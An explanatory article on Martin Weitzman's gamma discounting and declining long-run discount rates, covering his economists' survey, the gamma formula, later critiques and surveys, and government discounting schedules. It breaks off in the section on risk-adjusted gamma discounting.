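# Weitzman's "Gamma Discounting" (2001) and Declining Long-Run Discount Rates

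## How disagreement about a constant rate produces a declining one

Gamma discounting is a method for valuing costs and benefits decades or centuries ahead when experts disagree about the discount rate. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman set it out in *Gamma Discounting* (2001). He showed that even if each expert believes in a different constant rate, averaging the present values those rates give a future benefit produces an effective rate that starts at the experts' mean and falls the further ahead the benefit lies.

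Evaluating a project with costs now and benefits later requires comparing the value of consumption at different dates. Greaves's *Discounting for climate change* defines the discount factor for a later date as the most consumption society should be willing to give up today for one extra unit at that date. The discount rate is the yearly percentage at which this factor shrinks as the date moves further away. With a constant rate r, the factor at t years is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. At a rate of 1%, one unit of benefit a century away is worth 0.37 units now, and at 4% it is worth 0.018.

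Economists usually build the rate up from the Ramsey rule, which goes back to a 1928 paper by the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here δ is pure time preference, the discount on people's wellbeing merely because it comes later. In the other term, g is the growth rate of consumption per head, and η measures how fast an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer (at η = 1, someone twice as rich gets half as much benefit from it). Arrow, Cropper and colleagues (2014) point out in *Should Governments Use a Declining Discount Rate in Project Analysis?* that if consumption per head grows at 1.3% a year, people two centuries from now will consume more than thirteen times as much as people today, so an extra dollar will do less for them.

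Authors who accept the rule still use very different values in it. Of the published values that Greaves collects, those from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics are δ = 0.1%, η = 1 and g = 1.3%, which give a discount rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus's 2008 values are δ = 1%, η = 2 and g = 2%, which give 5%. The discount factor for a benefit a century away is 0.25 at Stern's rate and 0.007 at Nordhaus's. The disagreement is partly ethical, since δ is a judgement about how much later people count, and partly about forecasting.

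Any constant positive discount rate shrinks the value of the far future to almost nothing. At 6%, which Weitzman (2009), in *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting*, takes as roughly the average after-tax return on capital, the discount factor is 0.002 after one century and about two parts in a hundred million after three. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, found the relative shrinkage even more disturbing than the absolute one. At 4% a year, a cataclysm four centuries away should matter only one fifty-fifth as much today as the same cataclysm three centuries away. Yet he wrote that "almost no one really feels this way about the distant future".

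That is only an intuition, and a defender of constant rates could reply that people are bad at imagining compound interest. Weitzman answered by keeping compound interest and adding uncertainty about the rate.

### Why the average runs over factors

Suppose that 1% and 7% are equally likely to be the right discount rate. The present value of a benefit a century away is the benefit multiplied by a discount factor, which is 0.368 if 1% is right and 0.0009 if 7% is right. The expected present value is the benefit multiplied by the average of these factors, 0.184. Discounting at the average rate, 4%, gives a factor of only 0.018, about a tenth as much.

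A constant rate of about 1.7% would make one unit in a hundred years worth 0.184 today. This is the horizon rate, the single rate that covers the whole period from now to a given date. The marginal rate is the effective rate between one future year and the next. It falls faster than the horizon rate because the horizon rate also includes the heavier discounting of the early years. Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, give the horizon rates for this example, and the other columns follow from the same arithmetic.

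| Years ahead | Factor at 1% | Factor at 7% | Average factor | Horizon rate | Marginal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.932 | 0.961 | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| 30 | 0.741 | 0.122 | 0.432 | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.0009 | 0.184 | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 400 | 0.018 | under 10⁻¹² | 0.009 | 1.2% | 1.0% |

By year 100, the 7% rate contributes almost nothing to the average discount factor, which is about half the 1% factor from then on. This halving adds about 0.7 percentage points to the annual horizon rate when spread over one century, but less than 0.2 points when spread over four. The horizon rate therefore keeps falling slowly toward 1% long after the marginal rate has reached it.

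In Newell and Pizer's (2003) version of the example, a benefit of $1,000 in 200 years is worth 34 cents today at the average rate of 4%, but $68 if one averages the present values at the two rates.

The general reason is Jensen's inequality. As the rate rises, the discount factor falls steeply at first and then more slowly, so the average of the discount factors at two rates is higher than the discount factor at the average rate. This curvature is stronger for more distant dates. The effect also depends on how far apart the rates are. With 3% and 5% in place of 1% and 7%, the mean is still 4%, but Freeman and Groom find a horizon rate of 3.6% at 100 years and 3.2% at 400.

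### The 1998 proposition

Weitzman proved the general version for any number of possible futures. Scenario j has probability pⱼ and its own path of discount rates, which may begin near today's rate but settles at some long-run value rⱼ. If aⱼ(t) is the discount factor in scenario j, the effective discount factor is the probability-weighted average

A(t) = p₁a₁(t) + p₂a₂(t) + …

The proposition is that, for dates far enough away, the marginal rate belonging to A(t) approaches the lowest of the long-run rates.

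The proof takes a few lines. Differentiate A(t) to find how fast it shrinks, divide by A(t) itself, and the marginal rate turns out to be a weighted average of the scenarios' rates. The weight on scenario j is pⱼaⱼ(t)/A(t), its probability times its discount factor, as a share of the total. These weights change with the date. Let scenario 1 have the lowest rate. With constant rates, the weight on any other scenario relative to scenario 1 is

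(pⱼ/p₁) × e^(−(rⱼ − r₁)t)

Because rⱼ is larger than r₁, this ratio goes to zero, and scenario 1 ends up with all the weight. Weitzman later wrote that the higher rates "discount themselves exponentially out of existence".

The probabilities assigned to the rates determine only their initial weights. If 7% has a probability of 99 in 100 and 1% has a probability of 1 in 100, the 1% rate still has the larger weight after about 77 years. The long-run discount rate therefore depends much more on which low rates one considers possible than on how likely one thinks they are.

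Weitzman also showed that when the rate within each scenario is constant, the marginal rate falls at a speed equal to the variance of the scenarios' rates, calculated with the shifting weights. The marginal rate therefore falls quickly when the scenarios' rates differ widely, and the decline slows toward zero as the weight concentrates on one scenario.

A declining rate still discounts the near term. If everyone agrees on a rate for the next fifty years, everything beyond year fifty is discounted by at least fifty years at that rate. The decline reduces only the discounting between one distant date and another, which was the subject of the complaint about three and four centuries.

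The proposition assumes that the project is too small relative to the world economy to change the discount rate, and that its payoff is uncorrelated with the state of the world. A sea wall that does most of its good in futures where people are poor violates the second assumption, since an extra unit of payoff is worth more in those futures. Weitzman says that one can adapt the model to such cases, but the mathematics becomes messier. The proposition also assumes that the long-run rates are zero or higher.

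The decline depends on the assumption that rates persist. If a fresh coin toss each year set the rate at 1% or 7%, every year would multiply the effective discount factor by the same average, about 0.961, and the marginal rate would stay at just under 4% for ever. Arrow and colleagues show that the rate declines only if uncertainty about it is positively correlated over time, so that a low rate now makes a low rate later more likely. Gamma discounting takes the extreme case. *The Discounting Premium Puzzle* (Gollier, van der Ploeg and Zheng, 2022) describes the model as implicitly assuming that consumption grows at one constant rate for ever, with only the value of that rate unknown today. Weitzman defended strong persistence by pointing to how little anyone in 1900 could have foreseen of the economy a century later. He added that rates which drift back to a known average very slowly would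 give nearly the same result for some centuries, though not for millennia.

The argument also assumes that expected value in today's money is the right thing to maximise. Greaves notes that Weitzman never justified this premise from first principles. The economist Christian Gollier later showed that averaging values at the project's final date reverses the result.

### The survey

The 1998 argument does not specify the probabilities. To estimate them, Weitzman emailed economists with doctorates and asked which real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate they thought one should use, all things considered, to discount the expected benefits and costs of projects against climate change. He told them that he wanted the rate for future goods and services, and Jouini and Napp (2008), in *How to aggregate experts discount rates*, quote his warning against confusing it with pure time preference. In the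 Ramsey rule, the rate he wanted is r, the whole sum, and pure time preference is δ. He also wanted a quick answer, and Freeman and Groom report that the accompanying text used phrases such as "gut feeling". They argue that the question left open whether respondents should make a forecast or an ethical judgement.

According to Richard Tresch's textbook chapter *The Rate of Discount for Public Investments*, many economists disliked having to name a single rate, but most did so when Weitzman pressed them. He received 2,160 replies from 48 countries. They ranged from −3% to +27%, though the great majority were between 1% and 6% and only three were negative. The most common answer was 2%. Gollier and colleagues give the mean as 3.96% and the standard deviation as 2.94%. Weitzman also surveyed a smaller, separate panel of leading economists and got similar results.

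The economists' typical answer was about 4%, give or take 3 points. Weitzman treated each reply as an equally likely value of the true rate and averaged the corresponding discount factors.

### The formula

Weitzman could have averaged the 2,160 discount factors directly, but he noticed that the replies roughly followed a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve over the positive numbers with a hump at low values and a long tail to the right. Two parameters, α and β, determine the curve. The relative frequency of a rate x is proportional to x^(α−1) × e^(−βx), the mean is α/β and the variance is α/β².

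This choice makes the algebra easy. Averaging discount factors means multiplying each frequency by e^(−xt) and adding up over all x. But e^(−xt) times e^(−βx) is just e^(−(β+t)x), so the product is another gamma curve with β + t in place of β. The known formula for the area under such a curve gives

A(t) = (β/(β + t))^α

and the marginal rate, the speed at which this shrinks, is α/(β + t). Now write μ for the mean of the replies and σ for their standard deviation, so that α = μ²/σ² and β = μ/σ². The effective discount factor becomes

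A(t) = (1 + tσ²/μ)^(−μ²/σ²)

and the marginal rate becomes

μ / (1 + tσ²/μ)

At t = 0 the marginal rate is μ, the unweighted average of the replies. If everybody agrees, σ is zero and the rate stays at μ. Otherwise it falls toward zero, the lower bound of the gamma distribution, as t increases.

Take the rounded survey figures, μ = 4% and σ = 3%. Then σ²/μ is 0.0225 and μ²/σ² is about 1.78. At 100 years the bracket is 1 + 2.25 = 3.25, so the marginal rate is 4%/3.25, or about 1.2%. The factor is 3.25^(−1.78) = 0.123, which corresponds to a horizon rate of about 2.1%. Other dates go the same way:

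| Years ahead | Marginal rate | Horizon rate | Effective factor | Factor at a constant 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.4% | 3.1% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 1.2% | 2.1% | 0.123 | 0.018 |
| 200 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 0.048 | 0.0003 |
| 300 | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.026 | 0.000006 |
| 400 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.017 | 0.0000001 |

The method barely changes the present value of a benefit thirty years away, compared with discounting at a constant 4%. It multiplies the value by nearly seven at a century and by well over a hundred thousand at four centuries. The cataclysm in 400 years now counts for about 64% as much as the one in 300 years, whereas at a constant 4% it would count for less than 2% as much. These differences all come from the spread in the economists' rates. If the rates had clustered around 4% with a standard deviation of 1%, the marginal rate at 100 years would still be 3.2%.

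For practical use, Weitzman recommended a stepped schedule, which Arrow and colleagues reproduce with his names for the periods: 4% in the "Immediate Future" (years 1 to 5), 3% in the "Near Future" (6 to 25), 2% in the "Medium Future" (26 to 75), 1% in the "Distant Future" (76 to 300) and 0% after that. The steps nearly match the formula's marginal rate rounded to the nearest whole per cent, since that rate falls below 3.5% in year 6, 2.5% in year 27, 1.5% in year 74 and 0.5% in year 311. The rounding makes little difference before the last step. At 100 years, the schedule gives a discount factor of 0.129 and the formula gives 0.123. After year 300, the zero rate holds the schedule's factor at about 0.017 for ever, while the formula's factor keeps falling and reaches 0.004 after a thousand years.

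### Reading the published numbers

Some published figures are marginal rates and others are horizon rates, so they can appear to disagree more than they do. Weitzman's schedule gives a marginal rate of 1% for year 100, while Freeman and Groom report a horizon rate of 2.41%. Most of that gap comes from the difference in definition, because the marginal rate on Freeman and Groom's curve at year 100 is about 1.6%.

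The rest comes from how they fitted the curve. Matching the mean and standard deviation of the replies, as in the worked numbers here, gives α = 1.78 and β = 44. Freeman and Groom used only the positive replies and fitted them by maximum likelihood, which finds the curve that makes the observed replies most probable. They got α = 2.54 and β = 63.08. Their curve has the same mean of about 4% but a standard deviation closer to 2.5%, so the discount rate declines more slowly. The horizon rate at 400 years is 1.27%, compared with 1.0%.

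Using the fitted gamma curve instead of the raw survey replies makes little difference to one policy number, the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of the damage from emitting one more ton. Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, found that the two distributions gave answers roughly 5% apart. Moving from a constant rate at the survey mean to the gamma schedule raised the social cost of carbon by 70%.

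Over very long horizons the curve matters a great deal, because it leaves out the negative replies. At a rate of −3%, a benefit 400 years away is worth about 163,000 times as much as the same benefit today. Even averaged over 2,160 replies, a single answer of −3% lifts the average factor above 75, outweighing all the others. Leaving out such replies is sensible, and the 1998 proposition requires it, but low positive answers also have a disproportionate, though smaller, effect. Rates below 1% make up about 11% of the gamma curve with mean 4% and standard deviation 3%, but they carry about half of the weight in the marginal rate at year 100 and about 95% of it at year 400.

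## What the spread of answers measures

Whether the lowest answers deserve so much weight depends on why the economists disagreed. If one answers 1% and another 7%, they may hold different values, with one thinking that people in the next century matter almost as much as people alive now and the other disagreeing. Or both may be forecasting the same quantity, such as the average return on safe investments over the next hundred years, in which case at least one of them is wrong. Rates can also be uncertain without any disagreement, since economists who agree about how interest rates behave still cannot know whether rates will be high or low in 2150.

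These cases call for different calculations. Forecasts of one quantity contain errors that partly cancel, so an analyst should pool the answers first and apply Weitzman's averaging only to the uncertainty that remains. Differences in values do not cancel, and asking more people only shows more precisely how much they differ. Movements in future interest rates call for an average over the paths rates might take, and a survey cannot reduce those movements. Weitzman put the whole spread of replies into his average of discount factors, which is a mistake if the replies were forecasts.

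### Forecasts pool and values do not

Freeman and Groom attribute the ambiguity of Weitzman's question to its wording. Respondents could take "interest rate" to mean that they should forecast market returns, or take the mention of climate change to mean that they should judge what is just between generations.

On the ethical reading, the standard deviation of the replies is the right measure of spread, and it stays about the same whether the survey covers 2,000 economists or 20,000. The horizon rate then falls as steeply as it does under gamma discounting, from 4.00% at one year to 1.27% at 400 years.

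On the forecasting reading, each reply equals the true average interest rate over the period plus an error. If the errors are unbiased, equally large on average and independent, the mean of n replies misses the truth by an error whose standard deviation is only σ/√n, the standard error. Averaging discount factors over this narrower distribution gives a horizon rate at t years of

mean reply − ½ × t × σ²/n

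With Weitzman's figures (σ = 2.94% and n = 2,160), the standard error is 0.06 percentage points. Even at 400 years, the horizon rate is less than 0.01 percentage points below the mean, so the decline almost disappears.

Economists learn from the same history and models, so their errors are correlated. Even a very large poll of them could not reveal the average interest rate of the next four centuries almost exactly, as it could if their errors were independent. Freeman and Groom therefore replace n with a smaller effective number of independent experts. In their most cautious case, they rank the forecasts by size and assume a correlation of nearly 0.99 between neighbours, which leaves the 2,160 replies with as much information as 12 independent ones. The 400-year rate is then 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% under gamma discounting. At 30 years, the figures are 97% and 82%.

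The number 12 is an assumption. Weitzman did not ask how respondents had reached their answers, so nobody can estimate the correlation from his data. A more basic problem is that an error shared by all forecasters shifts their answers together and does not affect the spread. Freeman and Groom's nearly flat schedule is a good correction for treating disagreement among forecasters as irreducible, but it may understate how uncertain the future rate is.

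They worked out what the choice of reading does to several long-term valuations:

| Present value | Constant 4% | Forecasts, 12 independent experts | Gamma discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social cost of carbon, $ per ton of carbon | 5.7 | 5.3 | 15.9 |
| Decommissioning closed British nuclear plants, £bn | 39.1 | 37.6 | 45.0 |
| The same decommissioning costs, 50 years later, £bn | 5.3 | 4.9 | 13.4 |
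| Benefits of the London–Birmingham high-speed railway, £bn | 14.0 | 12.9 | 21.0 |

Gamma discounting makes the social cost of carbon three times as high as it is when the survey answers are read as forecasts. The underlying damage estimates run for 400 years, and half the undiscounted damage arrives after year 170, so the social cost of carbon depends heavily on long-run discount rates.

Many replies probably mixed forecasts with ethical judgements. Stern and Nordhaus, for instance, differ about growth as well as pure time preference, and their growth forecasts can eventually be checked against actual growth. Freeman and Groom recommend pooling the forecast part of such answers and leaving the ethical part as it is. The resulting schedule is flatter than Weitzman's even if every respondent was thinking about ethics.

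### Ways of combining values

Even if the replies were purely ethical, a planner would still need a reason to average the discount factors and give each respondent equal weight. Jouini, Marin and Napp (2010), in *Discounting and divergence of opinion*, offer a possible justification by imagining a market, as Jouini and Napp had done in a simpler model. Each expert becomes a trader with a share of the economy's wealth and their own pure time preference and growth forecast. The traders buy and sell claims to consumption at future dates. Impatient traders sell claims to later consumption to consume more now, while patient traders and those who expect hard times buy them. The planner uses today's market price of one unit of consumption in year t as the discount factor for that year.

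If all the traders have logarithmic utility, which means η = 1 in the Ramsey rule, this price is a weighted average of the discount factors that the experts would recommend:

A(t) = k₁e^(−r₁t) + k₂e^(−r₂t) + …

The weight kᵢ is proportional to wᵢδᵢ, the expert's wealth multiplied by their pure time preference, because a trader with logarithmic utility consumes a fraction δ of their wealth each year. The weight is therefore that trader's share of today's consumption.

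Impatient experts therefore get more weight. For example, one group might have δ = 1% and g = 2.5%, for a rate of 3.5%, and an equally wealthy group might have Stern's δ = 0.1% and g = 1.3%, for a rate of 1.4%. Averaging their discount factors equally gives a horizon rate of 1.98% at 100 years. The market weights are ten times larger for the first group, which raises the rate to 3.0%. Jouini and Napp applied the model to Weitzman's replies and got steps of about 5%, 4%, 3%, 1.5% and 0%, compared with his 4%, 3%, 2%, 1% and 0%. They had to infer statistically how much of the replies was pure time preference, and their best fit put its mean at 1.16%.

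The market model thus supports a declining rate but not, in general, Weitzman's equal weights. Equal weights require wᵢδᵢ to be the same for everyone. If the experts have equal wealth, they must therefore share one pure time preference. They also share η, so they can disagree only about growth, which is a question of forecasting, not ethics. The model also gives no weight to an expert who rejects pure time preference altogether, because the weight falls to zero as δ approaches zero.

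For other values of η, Jouini and colleagues show that the market discount factor is usually not an average of the experts' factors. Disagreement about growth pushes the market rate up or down, sometimes beyond the highest or lowest individual recommendation. In the long run, the market rate still approaches the lowest of the individual long-run rates. That lowest rate may come from the expert who is most pessimistic about growth, even irrationally so, rather than from the most patient one.

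Equal weights have a more direct defence. Heal and Millner, in *Agreeing to disagree on climate policy*, treat the discount rate as an ethical starting point on which many opinions are legitimate and none is privileged. They show that combining the opinions efficiently gives a rate that declines to the lowest in the population. Freeman and Groom (2016), in *How certain are we about the certainty-equivalent long term social discount rate?*, give the conditions under which this rate matches Weitzman's average. Everyone must have logarithmic utility and the same growth forecast, and the planner must give each person's view of social welfare the same weight. Under these conditions, people disagree only about pure time preference.

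The choice of weights matters a great deal. In the same paper, Freeman and Groom imagine advisers who agree only that the weighted replies should lie between 0% and about 19% and have a mean of 4.03%. The horizon rate at 100 years could then be anything from 0.2% to 4.0%. If the advisers also agree on the standard deviation, the range narrows to 1.1% to 3.5%. If they agree on how lopsided and heavy-tailed the distribution is as well, the range is still 1.7% to 2.5%, and the social cost of carbon lies between $13.6 and $46.1 per ton of carbon.

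Another objection is that societies often settle conflicts of value by voting. The economist Geoffrey Heal has pointed out that majority rule and several other plausible procedures select the median opinion. The median reply to Weitzman's survey was 3%, so a planner who adopted it would discount at 3% forever.

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Discounting by committee*, strengthen this objection. In their model, a new committee meets at every moment to decide how much of a public asset to consume, and its members disagree about pure time preference. If each committee maximises a weighted sum of its members' views of social welfare, patient members have most of the influence over its plans for distant dates, because their discount factors shrink least, and the committee's discount rate therefore declines. But when a distant date arrives, the committee then in office restores the original weights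 and consumes more than the earlier committee had planned.

Each committee foresees this and adjusts. When η = 1, the committees end up following the path that a single person would choose with a constant pure time preference equal to the harmonic mean of the members' values. For three equally weighted members at 1%, 2% and 6%, that mean is 1.8%. The committees never carry out the declining schedule, and each considers the result inefficient. If they vote instead of averaging, they follow the plan preferred by the median member, here the one at 2%. Millner and Heal prove that a majority prefers this plan to the outcome of averaging, whatever the weights.

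The result depends on later committees being free to change course. A government that could bind its successors could carry out a declining schedule, but it would impose on them a weighting they would not choose themselves.

### Later surveys

Weitzman asked only for a final rate, so his data cannot separate disagreements about values from disagreements about forecasts. In *Discounting disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues asked for its components too. They identified 627 potential experts, most of whom had published articles on social discounting in leading economics journals since 2000, and received 185 sets of numerical answers in 2014. The questions covered pure time preference, η, long-run growth, the risk-free interest rate, and the social discount rate they would recommend for projects lasting more than a century.

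| Quantity | Mean | Median | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended social discount rate | 2.27% | 2% | 2% |
| Pure time preference (δ) | 1.10% | 0.5% | 0% |
| η | 1.35 | 1 | 1 |
| Growth of consumption per head (g) | 1.70% | 1.6% | 2% |
| Risk-free interest rate | 2.38% | 2% | 2% |

The mean pure time preference is close to the 1.16% that Jouini and Napp inferred from Weitzman's replies. But the most common answer was zero, and 38% of respondents chose 0.1% or less. The market model would give these respondents almost no weight.

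Drupp and colleagues also asked how much a government should rely on ethical considerations and how much on forecasts of financial returns. About 80% of the experts wanted some of both, with an average weight of 62% on ethics. This is good evidence that answers to such surveys mix values with forecasts, although these respondents were specialists and Weitzman's much larger group may have thought differently. A respondent who relied wholly on forecasts would typically recommend a rate 2 percentage points higher than one who relied wholly on ethics.

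Few experts simply applied the Ramsey rule. Combining each person's own δ, η and g gives an average rate of 3.48%, well above the average of 2.27% they recommended, and the implied and recommended rates matched for only 36 people. In their comments, respondents gave reasons for departing from the rule, including the increasing scarcity of natural goods and uncertainty about growth.

The new answers are lower and less spread out than those in Weitzman's survey, with a standard deviation of 1.62%. Under the gamma formula they give a marginal rate of about 1.1% at 100 years, nearly the same as the 1.2% from his survey, even though the two groups of economists differ a good deal about how to discount the next few decades.

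Drupp and colleagues also asked each expert for the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending. For 77% of the experts, that range included 2%, and 92% could accept some rate between 1% and 3%. Single recommendations therefore exaggerate the disagreement a planner has to settle, because someone who answers 3% may also accept 2%. Drupp and colleagues found no agreed theory for combining the answers, so they suggest 2% as the rate with the widest support.

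Dong and colleagues studied the public instead of economists, using an existing survey of 79,273 people in 76 countries. Respondents had answered a general question about their willingness to give something up now for a later benefit, then made a series of choices between money today and money in a year. Similar questions measured willingness to take risks. The researchers converted each person's answers into values of δ and η and calculated a social cost of carbon from each pair. The average across individuals was $30.5 per ton of carbon, 5.6 times the $5.4 they got from using the average δ and η.

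The direction of this effect is much more certain than its size. People's choices about their own money over one year may be a poor guide to how they think a government should treat the next few centuries. To obtain values of δ and η, Dong and colleagues also had to rescale the answers, using a scale taken from the economists in Drupp's survey. Alternative versions of this step gave factors of 4.1 and 14.4, and the full set of sensitivity tests gave factors from 2.7 to 195.

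The distribution also shows how much the result depends on the rule for combining values. The median respondent's social cost of carbon was $7, while the average was about $31, higher than the figures of roughly three-quarters of respondents. If people voted directly on the number, and each preferred figures closer to their own, nearly all of the increase would disappear.

### Interest-rate history and government schedules

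A government can avoid the problem of combining opinions by estimating how much interest rates actually move. Newell and Pizer did this with two centuries of data on American government bonds. In the simple model that Cropper, Freeman and colleagues, in *Declining Discount Rates*, use to explain the approach, the interest rate in year t is a long-run average π plus a disturbance eₜ:

rₜ = π + eₜ, where eₜ = a × eₜ₋₁ + uₜ

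Here uₜ is a new shock and a is the share of last year's disturbance that carries over. If a is 0, each year is independent and the effective discount rate stays constant, as with a yearly coin toss. If a is between 0 and 1, rates drift back towards their average. If a is 1, every shock is permanent and the interest rate follows a random walk. One then simulates many interest-rate paths, calculates the discount factor along each, and averages the factors.

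Newell and Pizer concluded that a random walk fitted the American data better than a model in which rates return to a long-run average. Starting from 4%, the random walk gave a marginal rate of 2% after 100 years, 1% after 200 and 0.5% after 300. The 300-year rate equals the one from Weitzman's formula, although it does not depend on disagreement among economists.

This is probably the firmest empirical basis for a declining rate, but it has weaknesses. Two centuries of data contain very few century-long swings, so they cannot show whether shocks to interest rates last for centuries or eventually fade. Later researchers preferred more flexible models and got different discount rate schedules. Freeman and Groom add that a government bond yield is the right discount rate only under restrictive assumptions. Even if the final payment on a distant claim is certain, its market price before then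 is not, and investors may demand a higher return for bearing that risk.

Britain combined the historical method with the Ramsey rule. In 2003 the Treasury set a starting rate of 3.5%, from δ = 1.5%, η = 1 and g = 2%. Its δ included the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out the returns on all projects. The rate of decline followed Newell and Pizer's random walk, which was based on American bond yields. The marginal rate fell to 3% after year 30, 2.5% after year 75, 2% after year 125, 1.5% after year 200 and 1% after year 300. In Freeman and Groom's calculations, this schedule gives a social cost of carbon of $10.2, about midway between the values at a constant 4% and under gamma discounting.

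The French schedule of 2005 was simpler, with a rate of 4% for the first thirty years and 2% afterwards. Cropper and colleagues report that it roughly matches a Ramsey rule with δ = 1% and η = 2, given a one-in-three chance of 0.5% growth and a two-in-three chance of 2% growth. The two growth rates imply discount rates of 2% and 5%, whose weighted average is 4%, the French starting rate. Under Weitzman's 1998 proposition, the lower of the two is the rate for the distant future.

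The United States kept constant rates. In 2003, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to calculate costs and benefits at both 7%, the pre-tax return on private investment, and 3%, the return on government bonds. It allowed a lower constant rate as an additional test for projects that affect later generations. After 100 years, the British schedule and the American 3% rate both give a discount factor of about 0.05. After 300 years, the British factor is roughly ten times the American one.

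Cropper and colleagues urged the US government in 2014 to consider a declining schedule of discount rates. The Office of Management and Budget revised its guidance in November 2023 and adopted 2% as the default rate. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version.

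## Whether present values are the right thing to average

Under Weitzman's method, an analyst calculates a project's net value in today's money under each possible discount rate and approves the project if the average, its expected net present value, is positive. An equally natural rule reverses his conclusion that discount rates should decline over time.

Gollier (2003), in *Maximizing the expected net future value as an alternative strategy*, imagines a project that is certain to earn 1% a year for 200 years. Experts are evenly split over whether capital elsewhere will earn 5% or nothing. A dollar put into the project becomes about $7. A dollar invested elsewhere becomes either $1 or about $17,000, and the average of the two is more than a thousand times the project's payoff. Someone who cares only about the average outcome in year 200 should therefore reject the project, yet its expected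 net present value is high. The $7 is worth $7 today if capital earns nothing and almost nothing if capital earns 5%, so its average present value is well over $3, for an outlay of $1.

Gollier's alternative is to convert everything into money at the project's final date and approve the project if the average, its expected net future value, is positive. He proved that the horizon rate then rises with distance and approaches the highest possible rate. With 1% and 7% equally likely, as in Weitzman's kind of example, the two rules compare as follows:

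| Years ahead | Horizon rate, present value | Horizon rate, future value | Payoff needed per unit of cost, present value | Payoff needed per unit of cost, future value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 30 | 2.8% | 5.2% | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 1.7% | 6.3% | 5.4 | 550 |
| 400 | 1.2% | 6.8% | 109 | 720 billion |

### Where the conflict comes from

Take a project that costs 1 unit today and pays 50 in a century. If the right rate is 1%, the project gains 17.4 units in today's money, or 47 in year-100 money. If the right rate is 7%, it loses 0.95 units in today's money, or 1,047 in year-100 money. The project passes under both rules at 1% and fails under both at 7%. The rules differ only in how they weigh the possible gain against the possible loss. The average is a gain of 8.2 units in today's money but a loss of 500 in year-100 money.

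Averaging present values treats a unit of consumption today as equally valuable in both scenarios, while averaging future values does the same for a unit in year 100. These assumptions can hardly both be true, because a century of 7% returns would leave people far richer than a century of 1% returns, and an extra unit would do them much less good.

Gollier described this as a choice about who bears the risk. With present values, the current generation bears it by adjusting how much it invests so that the future generation gets a fixed amount. With future values, the current generation invests a fixed amount and the future generation bears the risk. Gollier wrote that he and Weitzman were "both wrong" because neither had started from people's actual preferences.

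As Gollier later recounted, Hepburn and Groom (2007) showed in *Gamma discounting and expected net future value* that one can also convert the money to any date between the present and the benefit, and that each date gives a different schedule. In the 1% and 7% example, converting everything to year 50 gives a horizon rate of exactly 4% for a benefit in year 100. An analyst could get any rate from 1.7% to 6.3% by choosing the date.

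Greaves therefore goes back to expected utility theory, on which a project is worth doing if it raises expected wellbeing. In general, this test matches neither rule. Its result depends on how much an extra unit of consumption adds to wellbeing (the marginal utility of consumption) in each scenario and at each date.

### The Gollier–Weitzman resolution

Gollier and Weitzman applied this test in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (2009). They imagine an economy in which capital will earn a constant return r forever, but nobody yet knows r. A planner has to accept or reject a small, safe project just before everyone learns r and then chooses the best plan for saving and consumption.

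Let m₀ be marginal utility today and mₜ marginal utility in year t, with any pure time preference already included. A person who gives up one unit today can have e^(rt) extra units in year t. If that person has saved the right amount, the loss and the gain are equal:

m₀ = mₜ × e^(rt)

The project raises expected wellbeing if its benefit times the average of mₜ across scenarios is at least its cost times the average of m₀. Using the equation to replace mₜ gives an average of discount factors, as in Weitzman's rule, but with each scenario's probability multiplied by its m₀. Replacing m₀ instead gives an average of growth factors, as in Gollier's rule, but with each probability multiplied by mₜ. Both tests come from the same inequality, so they must give the same answer.

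The present-value and future-value versions both give a declining rate. In the present-value version, the weights do not depend on t, so the proof of the 1998 proposition still works and the rate falls toward the lowest possible one. In the future-value version, the weights change with t, and the high-return scenarios lose weight as people in them get richer.

The simplest case is logarithmic utility (η = 1). A higher return encourages people to save more, but it also makes them richer over their lifetimes, which encourages them to consume more now. With logarithmic utility these effects cancel, so people consume the same amount today whatever r turns out to be. Marginal utility today is then the same in every scenario, and Weitzman's original average needs no correction. In the 1% and 7% example, the present-value weights stay at one half each. In the future-value version, the weight on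 7% falls from one half to about 0.25%, and the payoff needed in year 100 drops from 550 to 5.4 per unit of cost, the same as Weitzman's.

For other values of η, the rate still declines to the same limit but starts at a different level. If η is above 1, people who learn that returns will be low cut their consumption at once to save more. This raises their marginal utility today and gives the low rates extra weight. If η is below 1, the high rates get the extra weight.

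Like the 1998 argument, the result depends on lasting shocks to the return on capital. A permanently low return means permanently slow growth, so the gap between the rich and poor scenarios widens every year. Cautious people respond to this growing risk by putting more aside for the distant future, which amounts to a lower discount rate. Gollier and Weitzman argue that even if returns drift back to an average, nobody knows that average exactly, so some of the uncertainty is permanent.

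This is a good answer to the original puzzle, but it covers only uncertainty about the return on capital and does not show that one should average the discount factors of economists who disagree about ethics. Weitzman's survey mixed empirical and ethical disagreement, and Greaves notes that most of the later models deal only with empirical uncertainty. Some moral philosophers would treat uncertainty about δ and η in the same way, by maximising expected value across the ethical views, but Greaves knew of no detailed attempt to do this for discounting. Arrow and colleagues held that ethical and empirical uncertainty need different treatment, but Greaves thought they gave no argument for this.

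### Adding risk aversion to the gamma formula

Weitzman went on to combine this model with the gamma distribution. He set pure time preference at zero, on ethical grounds, and assumed that η is above 1. People then consume a share of their capital proportional to r, so a scenario with half the return has half the initial consumption. The effective discount factor becomes

A(t) = (1 + tσ²/μ)^(−(μ²/σ² − η))

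where μ and σ are now the mean and standard deviation of the possible returns on capital. The only change from the original formula is the η in the exponent. His main example has μ = 6%, σ = 3% and η = 3, which reduces the formula to 1/(1 + 0.015t):

| Years ahead | Factor at a constant 6% | Gamma discounting | Risk-adjusted gamma discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.40 |
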